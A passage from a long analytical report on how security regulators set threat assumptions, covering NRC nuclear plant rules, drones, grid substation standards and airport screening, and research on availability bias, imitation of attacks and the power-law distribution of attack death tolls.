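The Department of Energy, like the NRC, oversees sites where saboteurs could release radiation. Its officials told GAO that they had used similar intelligence to set the number of attackers, and they showed the auditors a similar analysis of vehicle bombs. Yet the department's threat description for those sites included weapons that the NRC's left out. If the two agencies relied on much the same record of attacks, something other than that record accounts for the difference. The department runs its sites with public money, whereas the NRC regulates companies that have to pay for their own guards.

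GAO accepted that the commissioners could ask what a private guard force could reasonably face, but objected that they had never written down how to decide. Outsiders could not tell whether the commissioners considered cost, or how much help they assumed from the police and the army. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion, which is true, but criteria are meant to limit discretion. GAO recommended that the NRC set out the factors and how it would weigh them.

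GAO later marked its recommendations as implemented. The NRC assigned staff other than its threat analysts to collect industry comments, which they do only after the analysts have given managers a first assessment. On the criteria, GAO cited the 2007 rule, which clarified that the exemption for enemies of the United States concerned attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. That only partly defines what is too much for private guards, and GAO's closure note gives no factors or weights for deciding the rest.

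### Drones

By contrast, the NRC has had years of warnings about drones but has not required plants to defend against them. It decided against a requirement in 2019, after a two-year review (NucNet, 2019). NRC's *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security* (2020) explains the reasoning. An analysis with Sandia National Laboratories had concluded that plants had no serious weakness that someone could exploit with commercially available drones. Drones could spy on a site, but the threat description already assumed attackers with inside information.

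This argument was based on what drones could do rather than how often they had been used in attacks. In principle, that is the better way to judge a new method, but its weakness is that drones improve. In the Union of Concerned Scientists statement *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones*, Edwin Lyman objected that the NRC had ignored a wide range of threats and was out of step with the Department of Energy.

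Drone sightings have continued. Moltzen (2026), in *NRC Records*, counts 67 reports of drones over or near American nuclear facilities between February 2024 and March 2026. In one report, five drones came within 100 feet of the reactor at River Bend in Louisiana. In December 2025, according to an NRC log, a drone hovered over the north side of the Dresden plant in Illinois, above its water intake. In March 2026, guards and police at Byron, also in Illinois, watched two drones over the site, and activity continued until 1:30 a.m. The NRC closed the Dresden and Byron cases as unresolved.

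The reports are weak evidence that anyone intends to attack, since nobody knows who was flying the drones, but they are better evidence that a drone can reach a reactor and leave without anyone identifying its pilot. According to the NRC, plant guards have no authority to shoot drones down. FedScoop's *NNSA, counter-drone task force create framework for data sharing* reports that guards at the government's nuclear weapons sites do have that authority. The NRC has said that it knows of no specific, credible drone threat to an American plant. In 1979 it said much the same about every kind of attack, but it still wrote a threat description.

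### The 2026 proposal

The latest changes to the security rules did not follow an attack. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The agency published its proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, in June 2026.

Under the proposal, plants would still have to defend against the design basis threat. They must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel, but could choose instead to meet a new standard that requires them to keep any release of radiation below a set dose. The NRC would drop its minimum of ten armed responders per site, and with the commission's approval a plant could rely on the police alone. Guards would do two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of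 every year.

One small change repeats the reasoning used in 2003. The NRC would delete disease-causing agents from its definition of contraband because plants cannot reasonably be expected to identify them. This reason does not depend on whether anyone might bring such an agent in.

NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in an agency announcement that the existing rules "reflected the threats and technologies of the past". The NRC says that existing plants would meet the dose standard by continuing to prevent core damage and could keep their current security programmes, but Lyman thinks their owners will not want to. In UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he says that the rule is meant to save owners money and that police with other priorities may arrive late. He does welcome stricter protection for some reactor fuels that terrorists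 could use in a weapon.

The NRC expects the whole proposal, which also covers matters such as drug testing, to save about $45 million to $52 million a year. If a successful attack on a reactor would do $100 billion of damage, saving $50 million a year would be worthwhile only if the changes raised the annual chance of such an attack somewhere in the country by less than 1 in 2,000. The NRC cannot observe that increase, and a few decades without an attack could not show whether it was below this limit.

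The NRC extended the comment period in July. The security rule was evidently still a proposal in October, when the NRC described a rule on reusing test data as its first major change to reactor regulations under the president's order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Nuclear News reports that the NRC's rule on airliner impacts will lapse in 2027. In February the agency abandoned three planned security rules, one of which it had proposed in 2007, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026).

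Lyman (2026) argues in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that these changes undo the lesson of the September 11 attacks. He writes that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 had failed their mock attacks, and that the NRC was about to let operators run the tests themselves when the September 11 attacks made any weakening of security politically unpopular. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to run the tests. Lyman says that between 5 and 10 per cent of plants now fail each year, and blames the recent changes on industry pressure and fading memory of the attacks.

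Fading memory would be availability bias working in the opposite direction. But the same sequence would appear if the threat had declined, or if the industry had always wanted cheaper rules and now had a government that agreed. The NRC cites experience, saying that guard forces have mature training programmes and have consistently kept up their skills. Lyman's figures partly support this, since plants do much better than they did in the 1990s, though the tests may be the reason for the improvement.

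### Metcalf and the electricity grid

On 16 April 2013 someone cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, then fired rifles at its transformers for about nineteen minutes. The gunfire disabled seventeen transformers and caused about $15 million in damage. Operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. The police have never charged anyone.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered a mandatory standard for protecting substations in March 2014. This was nearly eleven months after the shooting, but only about a month after the *Wall Street Journal* published a detailed account of it and senators demanded action. Officials had known the main facts since 2013. The delay suggests that publicity influenced the timing more than the attack itself did, although regulators may also have needed some of those months to prepare.

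The resulting standard, CIP-014, came into force in 2015. Owners of large substations must first identify those whose loss could make the grid unstable or cause cascading failures, whether or not similar substations have been attacked. They must then assess the threat to each of these sites, considering its characteristics, the frequency, proximity and severity of past attacks on similar facilities, and any warnings from intelligence or the police.

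This division of labour is sensible because an owner can calculate the effects of losing a substation far more reliably than it can predict who might attack it. The wording about past attacks is more doubtful. An owner in a region with no recent shootings could read it as permission to expect none, but nobody had fired on a large substation near San Jose before the Metcalf attack in April 2013. An owner who follows the record closely will prepare for rifles, because Metcalf is the best-known case.

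The next notable attack had less effect on the rules. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 customers without power, some for days. Within two weeks, the federal regulator ordered a review of CIP-014. The following April, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's standards, reported that the evidence did not justify extending the standard to more substations. The Moore County attack caused a far worse blackout than the Metcalf attack, but the blackout was local, and the standard is meant to prevent failures that spread.

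### Shoes and liquids at airports

In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to light explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. American screeners began checking some passengers' shoes, but the Transportation Security Administration did not make everyone take them off until August 2006. That was just after British police had arrested a group planning to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, so someone who looked only at the date would connect the shoe rule with the wrong attack.

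The United States adopted its liquids rule much faster, banning almost all liquids from the cabin on 10 August 2006, the day the British announced the arrests. In December 1994 a terrorist had already smuggled a liquid explosive onto a Philippine airliner and killed a passenger, in a trial run for bombing about a dozen American airliners. For more than eleven years after that attack, passengers on domestic American flights could still carry bottles of liquid aboard.

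Forty-seven days after the ban, officials relaxed it to allow containers of up to 3.4 ounces (100 millilitres) in a small clear bag. The total ban was broader than they later thought necessary, but it was a reasonable stopgap. On the first day they did not know how many plotters were still free or how little liquid would bring down an aircraft, and the police and laboratories needed time to find out.

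Removing the shoe rule took far longer than imposing the liquids ban, which officials did within a day of a plot. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended the shoe rule in July 2025, almost nineteen years after it became a general requirement, citing better screening technology and other layers of security. She left the limit on liquids in place. No known shoe bomber had tried to board an American flight in those years, either because the rule deterred them or because nobody wanted to try. An official who lifts a rule just before an attack will be blamed for the attack, while the inconvenience of keeping the rule falls on passengers.

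### Timing, direction and size

Starting from attacks and checking whether rules followed is a fairer test than starting from a rule and looking back for an attack, because there are so many attacks that one can usually be found. The 1983 Beirut bombing and the 1994 bombing of a Philippine airliner were deadly warnings, but neither led to a lasting general rule at American plants or airports for about a decade. Most of the attacks that did lead to one were domestic or heavily publicised. This pattern fits availability bias, but it also fits a regulator who reasonably thinks that attacks in its own country are more relevant to its own sites.

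New rules usually address something the attackers did, but only if the defender can afford to stop it. The NRC therefore prepared for suicidal teams on the ground and left defense against aircraft to others.

We cannot tell from the record that a change was excessive. The dates and the published rule can be the same whether a regulator was overreacting or correcting an old mistake, and what the regulator had good reason to believe beforehand is often secret. An experimenter can avoid this problem by controlling what people are told before they judge a threat.

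## Experiments on which dangers people think of and which they miss

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) reports ten such experiments with about 1,500 people, mostly students. In one, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some recordings had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. Others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. One group wrote down the names they could remember, and on average recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another group of 99 people judged whether the recording had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

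Tversky and Kahneman call the rule of thumb behind availability bias the availability heuristic. It often works because common things are usually easier to remember, but in this experiment fame made the smaller group of names more memorable.

The recordings were so close to an even split that a slight bias was enough to produce a wrong answer. Another experiment better shows how large the error can be. The researchers asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first letter of a word or the third. For each letter, the median answer was that it comes first twice as often, but all five are more common in third place. K is about twice as common there, so the median answer for K was wrong by a factor of four. Words that start with K are easier to think of. Paying people for accuracy made no difference.

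People make similar mistakes about danger. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated the yearly deaths from 41 causes. They ranked the causes roughly correctly, but thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many. Many people were also very sure of their mistakes. In a related experiment, 30 per cent of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide was about 30 per cent more common.

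The estimates closely followed the number of deaths two local newspapers had reported from each cause, even after the researchers allowed for how common each cause really was. The papers may have shaped their readers' fears, or editors may have printed what readers already cared about. Either way, a planner who wants to know how common a kind of attack is should count cases in a register rather than rely on memory.

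### A car that will not start

Planners usually work from a list, so they need to notice what it leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice such omissions. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each main cause and smaller branches for the details. The one they used showed why a car might not start.

The full tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief. A seventh covered "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the list of named branches was probably incomplete. Ninety-three students saw the full tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Participants divided 100 failed starts among the branches they saw.

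Someone who noticed the gap would have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". Students with the full tree gave 39.0 per cent of failures to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8 per cent to "all other problems". Students who did not see those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 per cent under "all other problems", but they put only 14.0 per cent there. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, 13 with the full tree and 16 with a shorter one:

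| Participants | Missing branches | "All other problems", full tree | What it should have been, shorter tree | What people gave, shorter tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

People reassigned most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could still see. Among students who were not shown the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent, although they had learned nothing new about batteries.

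Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, which is a little harsh. With the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16 per cent for the students. Experience seems to have helped, although there were only 29 mechanics and they still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

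The participants could reasonably have assumed that an expert's list of causes included the main ones. This could explain many of the students' answers, but it is a weaker excuse for the mechanics, who must have dealt with faulty ignitions regularly. Planners may make the same assumption about an official list of threats. Unlisted attacks will get too little attention whether the planners forgot them or assumed the list covered every major threat.

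Suppose the manager of the gold refinery lists only the lorry bomb and the burglary through the roof, and leaves out the dishonest employee and the false delivery order, which together account for half of the real risk. A manager who did as well as the mechanics would put only about 20 per cent of the risk under "anything else", and would overspend on barriers and the roof. In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also thought that cars failed to start less often overall, so the manager might underestimate the total risk too.

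The layout of a list also affects how much weight people give each danger. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the branches had little effect, but people gave a cause more weight when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Fox suggests in *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty* that this happens because people start by dividing the probability equally among the possibilities they have in mind, then adjust too little. If a list has three attacks by outsiders and one by an insider, the insider attack starts at 25 per cent. Splitting the outsider attacks into seven lowers that starting figure to 12.5 per cent, although the actual danger is the same.

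Planners can also overlook combinations of attacks, because people are poor at estimating how many there are. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and another group five seconds to estimate the same product written in reverse. The median guesses were 512 and 2,250, far below the correct answer of 40,320. Planners like those at Saltmarsh, who had 72 possible attacks from only five choices, should calculate the number of combinations before deciding that they have covered most of them.

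### Why a named attack seems likelier

Naming a danger can make people worry about it more than about a broader category that includes it. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, asked people how much they would pay for life insurance on a flight. On average, they offered about $14 for cover against death from terrorism and about $12 for cover against death from any cause. The second policy covers terrorism and other causes too, so it cannot be worth less. The purchases were hypothetical and the gap was small, but people should have offered much less for the terrorism policy.

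In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory to explain such results. According to the theory, people judge the probability of a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. Each description A has a support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when the only alternative is B, is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

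A broad description tends to bring less evidence to mind than a list of what it covers. If A means the same as "A₁ or A₂", then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose that, for a refinery manager, "an attack on the refinery in the next ten years" has a support of 2 and "no attack" has a support of 8. The manager judges the chance of an attack to be 20 per cent. A consultant then asks about "a lorry bomb, a burglary, a theft by an employee or some other attack", which has a support of 3.5. The manager now judges the chance to be 3.5/11.5, or about 30 per cent, despite receiving no new information. One item can even have more support than the whole category that contains it, if "terrorism" brings to mind scenes that "any cause" does not.

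Tversky and Koehler asked 120 Stanford students to estimate the share of deaths from various causes. The students put natural causes at 58 per cent, but when the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73 per cent. Listing unnatural causes separately raised the total for those from 32 to 53 per cent. More than nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so separate listing made the estimate for natural causes more accurate but the one for unnatural causes less so.

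Writing out scenarios can therefore correct planners' neglect of a danger, but it can also exaggerate a danger that already gets too much attention. Planners still need detailed scenarios, but they can first estimate the overall chance of an attack, from records if possible, and then divide it among the scenarios. If the scenarios' chances add up to more than the original estimate, the planners should have to explain why.

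Professionals who work with probabilities make this mistake too. Fox and two colleagues found that professional options traders valued simple games of chance correctly, by multiplying each payoff by its probability. But when the payoffs depended on the closing prices of familiar shares, the probabilities the traders gave to specific outcomes added up to more than the probability they gave to the broader outcome that included them. The traders therefore asked too much for bets on the specific outcomes.

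A frightening description can also make people ignore probability. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports that people who read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water would pay about the same to remove the risk even when it was ten times larger. In another experiment, people wanted about the same payment to accept the risk of a painful but harmless electric shock whether the chance was 1 per cent or 100 per cent.

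Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that strong emotion leads people to focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is. A refinery manager who did this would spend the same on stopping a lorry bomb whether the yearly chance of one was 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000. Sunstein also thinks the lack of memorable recent attacks helps explain why airport security was lax before September 2001.

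### How long the effect of a disaster lasts

People in these experiments mostly had nothing at stake, so their answers may not show how they would spend their own money. Flood insurance purchases are a better guide. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Justin Gallagher (2014) tracked flood insurance across the United States before and after large regional floods. In flooded communities, the share of people with a policy rose by about 9 per cent in the year after a flood, then fell back to its old level over about nine years. In unflooded communities in the same television market, the rise was about a third as large.

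A town with 1,000 policies before the flood would have had about 1,090 a year later. This is a modest reaction, and some of it was probably sensible, since a flood is evidence about the local river. The decline is harder to justify, because a nine-year-old flood is still part of the river's record, and someone who remembered the whole record would not return to their original estimate. Gallagher found that the pattern best fits people who update their beliefs as Bayesians but forget earlier floods or never knew about them.

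This suggests that security planners may prepare too little for an attack once memories of the last one have faded. But floods are a poor guide to attacks in one respect, because attackers can seek out the least prepared targets.

Experience can also limit what people imagine. Slovic and colleagues quote a 1962 study of flood plains in which Robert Kates found that managers treated recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. For a planner looking for the worst plausible attack, this may be a more serious error than overestimating the chance of a repeat. Fox suggests that people may have made both errors after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, overestimating the chance of another successful bombing and underestimating the chance of an attack by other means, such as a hijacked aircraft. He has no measurements of what people believed.

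Insurers, who judge risk professionally, reacted much more strongly than the households in the flood study. *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2012) describes how, before September 2001, most American commercial policies covered damage from any cause they did not exclude, and they did not exclude terrorism. Insurers charged almost nothing for this coverage and set aside no reserves for it, even after the 1993 bombing caused $725 million of insured damage. In effect, they put close to zero under "all other problems". The attacks of September 2001 then caused about $40 billion of insured losses, and insurers either excluded terrorism or charged very high prices to cover it.

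Insurers' reaction to the September 2001 attacks could be availability bias, but careful insurers would also have raised their prices, because investigating every conceivable cause of loss costs too much and one terrorist campaign could produce enough claims at once to bankrupt a company. But Kunreuther and Pauly point out that careful insurers would have charged something for unknown catastrophes all along, so their prices would probably have risen less. They think it more likely that insurers ignored any danger whose probability seemed to be below some threshold, and could no longer ignore terrorism after the attacks. This would explain both why terrorism cover was almost free for years and why insurers suddenly withdrew it.

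### Tests on intelligence analysts

The work of intelligence analysts is closer to that of security planners. Richards Heuer introduced many analysts to this research through articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects these articles, which were based on a review of published psychology.

Heuer's best-known remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst writes down all the plausible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. The aim is to stop people from settling on their first idea and then looking only for evidence that supports it.

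In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested this method on 50 intelligence analysts. One group received training in the method and used it, while the other did neither. The analysts had to judge probabilities from evidence for which the researchers could calculate the right answers. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate than the untrained group's. Both groups also gave higher probabilities when a question listed the possibilities separately, as support theory predicts.

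The researchers reduced errors much more by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaging them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61 per cent. Planners could do the same with their own estimates, but it would not identify attacks missing from their list.

An earlier experiment was a little more favourable to Heuer's method. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that the method reduced the tendency to favour evidence for existing beliefs, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis. Professionals may already have had habits that served the same purpose, or they may have been harder to change.

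Experience can make some biases worse. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), Valerie Reyna and colleagues gave intelligence agents and students 30 choices between a safe option and a gamble, describing the same outcomes sometimes as gains and sometimes as losses. The wording influenced the agents more than the students, and the agents were more confident in their choices.

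Training in probability has had better results. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, studied a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence agencies. Volunteers who took a short course that included how to use the past frequency of similar events made forecasts 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than those of untrained volunteers.

But the tournament's organisers wrote the questions, whereas a planner first has to think of the possible attacks. The course might help a planner estimate the chance of a lorry bomb more accurately, but the results give no reason to think it would help them notice that they had forgotten to consider an attack by an insider.

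None of these experiments tested people who choose attack scenarios for reactors, substations or data centres. The NRC commissioned a review of research on how experts estimate probabilities, *Expert Estimation of Human Error Probabilities in Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (Stillwell, Seaver and Schwartz, 1982), but it was about mistakes by plant operators.

Facility planners may do better than the people in these experiments because they work in teams for months, while most participants worked alone for a few minutes. Their plans also go to regulators, and mock attackers look for weak points. But planners get less feedback than mechanics, who find out within hours whether a diagnosis was right. Most planners never see a real attack on their site. Of the mistakes in these experiments, planners seem most likely to overlook what is missing from a list, because experienced mechanics did so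 even with regular feedback.

A regulator could test this cheaply. It could give two groups of planners the same site plan and budget, but leave attacks by insiders off one group's list of threats. Both groups would divide the budget among the listed threats and "anything else". If the planners erred as much as the mechanics did, those with the shorter list would set aside for "anything else" only about half of what they should.

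## What attack records say about whether the next attack resembles the last

The researchers in those experiments could tell which answers were wrong because they knew the right ones. Nobody knows the true chance of an attack, and a planner who worries more just after an attack may be right to do so. A hijacker who escapes with the money may give other people the idea, whereas a car that fails to start does not make other cars fail.

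The refinery manager's estimate depends heavily on whether one bombing leads to others. After a bomb at another refinery, the manager's yearly figure rose from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,400, and 1 in 200 looked like an overreaction. That calculation assumed that one bombing has no influence on the next. If each bombing instead inspires an average of 0.75 more over the following months, and the imitators are equally likely to pick any of the country's 200 refineries, the manager's refinery faces a chance of about 1 in 270 from imitators alone. Adding the ordinary risk brings the total to about 1 in 220, so 1 in 200 would have been a good guess.

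### Hijackers who copied other hijackers

The figure of 0.75 comes from American hijackings. In November 1971 a man using the name D.B. Cooper threatened to blow up an airliner on its way to Seattle, collected $200,000 and parachuted out. The police never found him, and a rash of hijackings for money followed. In a 1986 study, Robert Holden fitted a mathematical model to American hijackings between 1968 and 1972 to measure how far each one encouraged others. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, report his estimates:

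| Purpose of the successful hijacking | Further attempts it inspired, on average | Median delay | Share of all such attempts due to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, such as a flight to Cuba | 0.75 | 60 days | 53% |
| Extortion | 2 | 44 days | 85% |

Imitators committed the same type of crime, so a successful hijacking for money led to more hijackings for money. Failed attempts had no measurable effect on later attempts, and hijackings abroad had no measurable effect on the American hijacking rate.

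Dugan and colleagues analyzed 828 attempts worldwide, all from before 1986. Attempts became more frequent after several successes close together, but less frequent after a cluster of attempts counted regardless of whether they succeeded.

This suggests that planners should expect fewer copies of a failed attack than of a successful one. But the researchers used the US Federal Aviation Administration's definition of success, under which hijackers must reach their destination without being killed or arrested on landing. By that definition the hijackings of 11 September 2001 failed. Dugan and colleagues point out that terrorists may count publicity as success, so they could copy an attack that the police consider a failure.

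### A rate that rises after each attack

Terrorist attacks cluster too. Porter and White (2012), in *Self-exciting hurdle models for terrorist activity*, studied attacks in Indonesia and what is now Timor-Leste from 1994 to 2007. In the first seven years, terrorists made 250 attacks on 158 separate days, including 36 on a single day. Porter and White used a self-exciting model, in which each attack raises the chance of more attacks for a time, much as a large earthquake sets off aftershocks:

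X(t) = B + α × [g(t − t₁) + g(t − t₂) + …]

Here X(t) is the rate of attack days on day t, and B is the rate once the influence of past attacks has died away. The earlier attack days are t₁, t₂ and so on. The function g spreads the influence of each attack day over the days that follow. Its values add up to 1, so α is the average number of extra attack days that each attack day produces. The chance of at least one attack on day t is 1 − e^(−X(t)), which is close to X(t) when X(t) is small.

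Porter and White estimated α at 0.89. Half of the extra attack days came within 16 days, but some came much later, which raised the average delay to about 38 days. In a quiet period, the chance of an attack somewhere in the country was about 1.2 per cent a day. A single attack would raise it to an average of about 4 per cent for the next 16 days, not counting attacks set off by the follow-up attacks. In the model, only about 31 of the 158 attack days came from the baseline, and the rest followed from earlier attacks.

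Some of this clustering probably has causes other than imitation. A political crisis can produce many attacks in the same few months even if the attackers pay no attention to one another. In Indonesia, for example, President Suharto fell from power in 1998, and East Timor voted for independence the next year amid widespread violence. Porter and White accept that outside causes may explain part of the pattern.

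Their test on the years 2001 to 2007 gives some idea of how much. They predicted each day from the days before it and scored each model against one with a constant rate. The best self-exciting model scored 27 points higher. A model without imitation, in which the rate rose and fell slowly over the years and with the seasons, scored almost 22 points higher, but nobody in 2000 could have known to choose it. The slow trend that best fitted the earlier years scored 18 points lower than the constant rate, because attacks peaked and then declined. The self-exciting model adapted without anyone having to guess the trend.

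Extra caution after an attack makes sense whether later attacks imitate the first or arise from the same conflict, but how long it should last depends on the cause. A wave of imitation may fade within months, whereas attacks driven by a conflict can continue as long as the conflict does. In *Dynamics of terrorism*, Hamilton and Hamilton (1983) fitted contagion models to data from 16 countries and found some evidence that waves of terrorism were harder to reverse in richer, more democratic and better educated societies.

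Porter and White did not take the location or method of the attacks into account, so their results are a reason to expect another attack soon, but not one at the same place or by the same method. If half of the follow-up attacks come within 16 days, nearly all of them will happen before a wall that takes a year to build is finished. Temporary measures, such as the extra guards that Saltmarsh could post for a month under the IAEA's alert levels, are better suited to this danger.

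### What happened after metal detectors

American airports introduced metal detectors and put police at passenger checkpoints in early 1973. According to Dugan and colleagues, there were 11 hijackings between 1973 and 1976, and the economist William Landes estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more without tighter security. But hijacking may have been declining anyway. In *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (1978), Landes counted 174 hijackings outside the United States from 1968 to 1972 and 56 afterwards, though many foreign airports were also tightening security.

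If hijackers copy successes, screening also prevents imitation. Dugan and colleagues found that the chance that a hijacking of a flight from an American airport would succeed dropped from 0.30 to 0.05 after the 1973 measures. Using Holden's estimate that each successful extortion led to two further attempts, each attempt would have led to roughly 0.6 more before the measures and 0.1 more after them.

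Terrorists who were blocked from one kind of attack could use another. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 and found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats but increased kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders explains that he and Sandler expected terrorists to behave like businesses, which switch to a similar option when one becomes more expensive.

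A 2006 review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention measures, the review found about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. It found no statistically significant change in the total number of attacks. Four of the studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they overlap heavily, and the five together offer much less evidence than five independent studies would.

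Even if one kidnapping replaced every hijacking the detectors prevented, the detectors could have saved lives, because a hijacker may hold two hundred people and a kidnapper one. But shifting attacks to other targets could also have lost lives. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but the harm to people was greater.

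Dugan and colleagues found that the 1973 measures clearly reduced hijackings by people who were not terrorists, but found no statistically significant effect on terrorist hijackings. This is weak evidence that terrorists were undeterred. The estimates correspond to a fall of about 63 per cent in the rate of non-terrorist hijackings and 47 per cent in the rate of terrorist ones, and the difference could easily be chance. If terrorists did keep hijacking, something other than metal detectors may explain the rise in their other attacks, because non-terrorists who hijacked planes for a free flight to Cuba are unlikely to have turned to assassination when they could no longer get a gun aboard.

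Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, followed the groups that had attacked aircraft before the detectors arrived. They describe increases in some other kinds of attack and decreases in others. They argue that substitution is "far from inevitable" and that protecting one target sometimes benefits others that nobody meant to protect.

A past attack becomes a less useful guide for planners once defenders have acted on it, though not everyone who planned a lorry bombing will switch to breaking in when a barrier stops them. Predicting what attackers will do instead requires a model of how they choose.

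### Why the worst attack so far is a poor upper limit

Past attacks are also a limited guide to how many people the next one will kill, because death tolls do not cluster around an average as adult heights do. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) found that deaths in terrorist attacks follow a power law, meaning that larger attacks become rarer at a steady rate but have no natural size limit. The paper used this finding to challenge the usual view that the deadliest attacks are outliers, different in kind from the rest.

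For attacks that kill at least ten people, the chance that an attack kills at least x is

P(X ≥ x) = (x / 10)^−(a − 1)

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, put the exponent a at 2.4, give or take 0.1. Attacks ten times as deadly are then 10^1.4, or about 25, times rarer. Out of 1,000 attacks that each kill at least ten people, the formula gives:

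| Deaths | Expected number of attacks |
|---|---|
| At least 100 | 40 |
| At least 1,000 | 1.6 |
| At least 2,749 (the toll used for New York on 11 September 2001) | 0.4 |

The same formula shows why the record is a poor upper limit for future attacks. An attack that breaks the record has a 2^−1.4 chance, or about 38 per cent, of at least doubling it. Kates's flood plain managers treated recent floods as the most they needed to worry about, and the same assumption about attacks would be badly wrong.

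Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance that at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001 would happen between 1968 and 2007. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from that period and removed the New York attack. The largest remaining attack was a 2007 truck bombing in Iraq that killed about 500 people. They then drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks and fitted a curve to each. The estimated chance was between 11 and 35 per cent, depending on the type of curve, and was similar when they used only attacks up to 1998. Someone who had studied the whole record before 2001, rather than only its worst attack, could have seen that a much larger attack was possible, though not that it would involve airliners.

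The range of 11 to 35 per cent understates the uncertainty because it covers only the central estimate for each curve. With 90 per cent confidence intervals, the range is 6 to 67 per cent. The lowest estimates come from curves that fit the data about as well as the power law but fall faster beyond the range of the data. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that critics in the journal's published discussion also questioned the assumption that attacks are independent and come from one unchanging pattern. Clauset and Woodard concede that the assumption cannot be strictly true, but think it reasonable for attacks worldwide over decades.

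Their forecast for 2012 to 2021 depended heavily on how many attacks there would be:

| Deadly attacks a year | Chance of at least one attack as large as New York's |
|---|---|
| 400 | 4–12% |
| 2,000 | 19–46% |
| 10,000 | 64–94% |

No single attack in that decade was as deadly as the one in New York. This is only weak evidence against the method, since that outcome had a more than 50% chance even under the middle forecast. In October 2023, Hamas's attack on Israel killed about 1,200 people, more than twice as many as the 2007 bombing.

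These results count against the recommendation in Sandia's training slides to plan only for typical attacks. If the power law held exactly, the deadliest tenth of attacks with at least ten deaths would cause about half of the deaths in such attacks. A planner who prepared only for the other nine-tenths would be ready for attacks that cause about half of the deaths.

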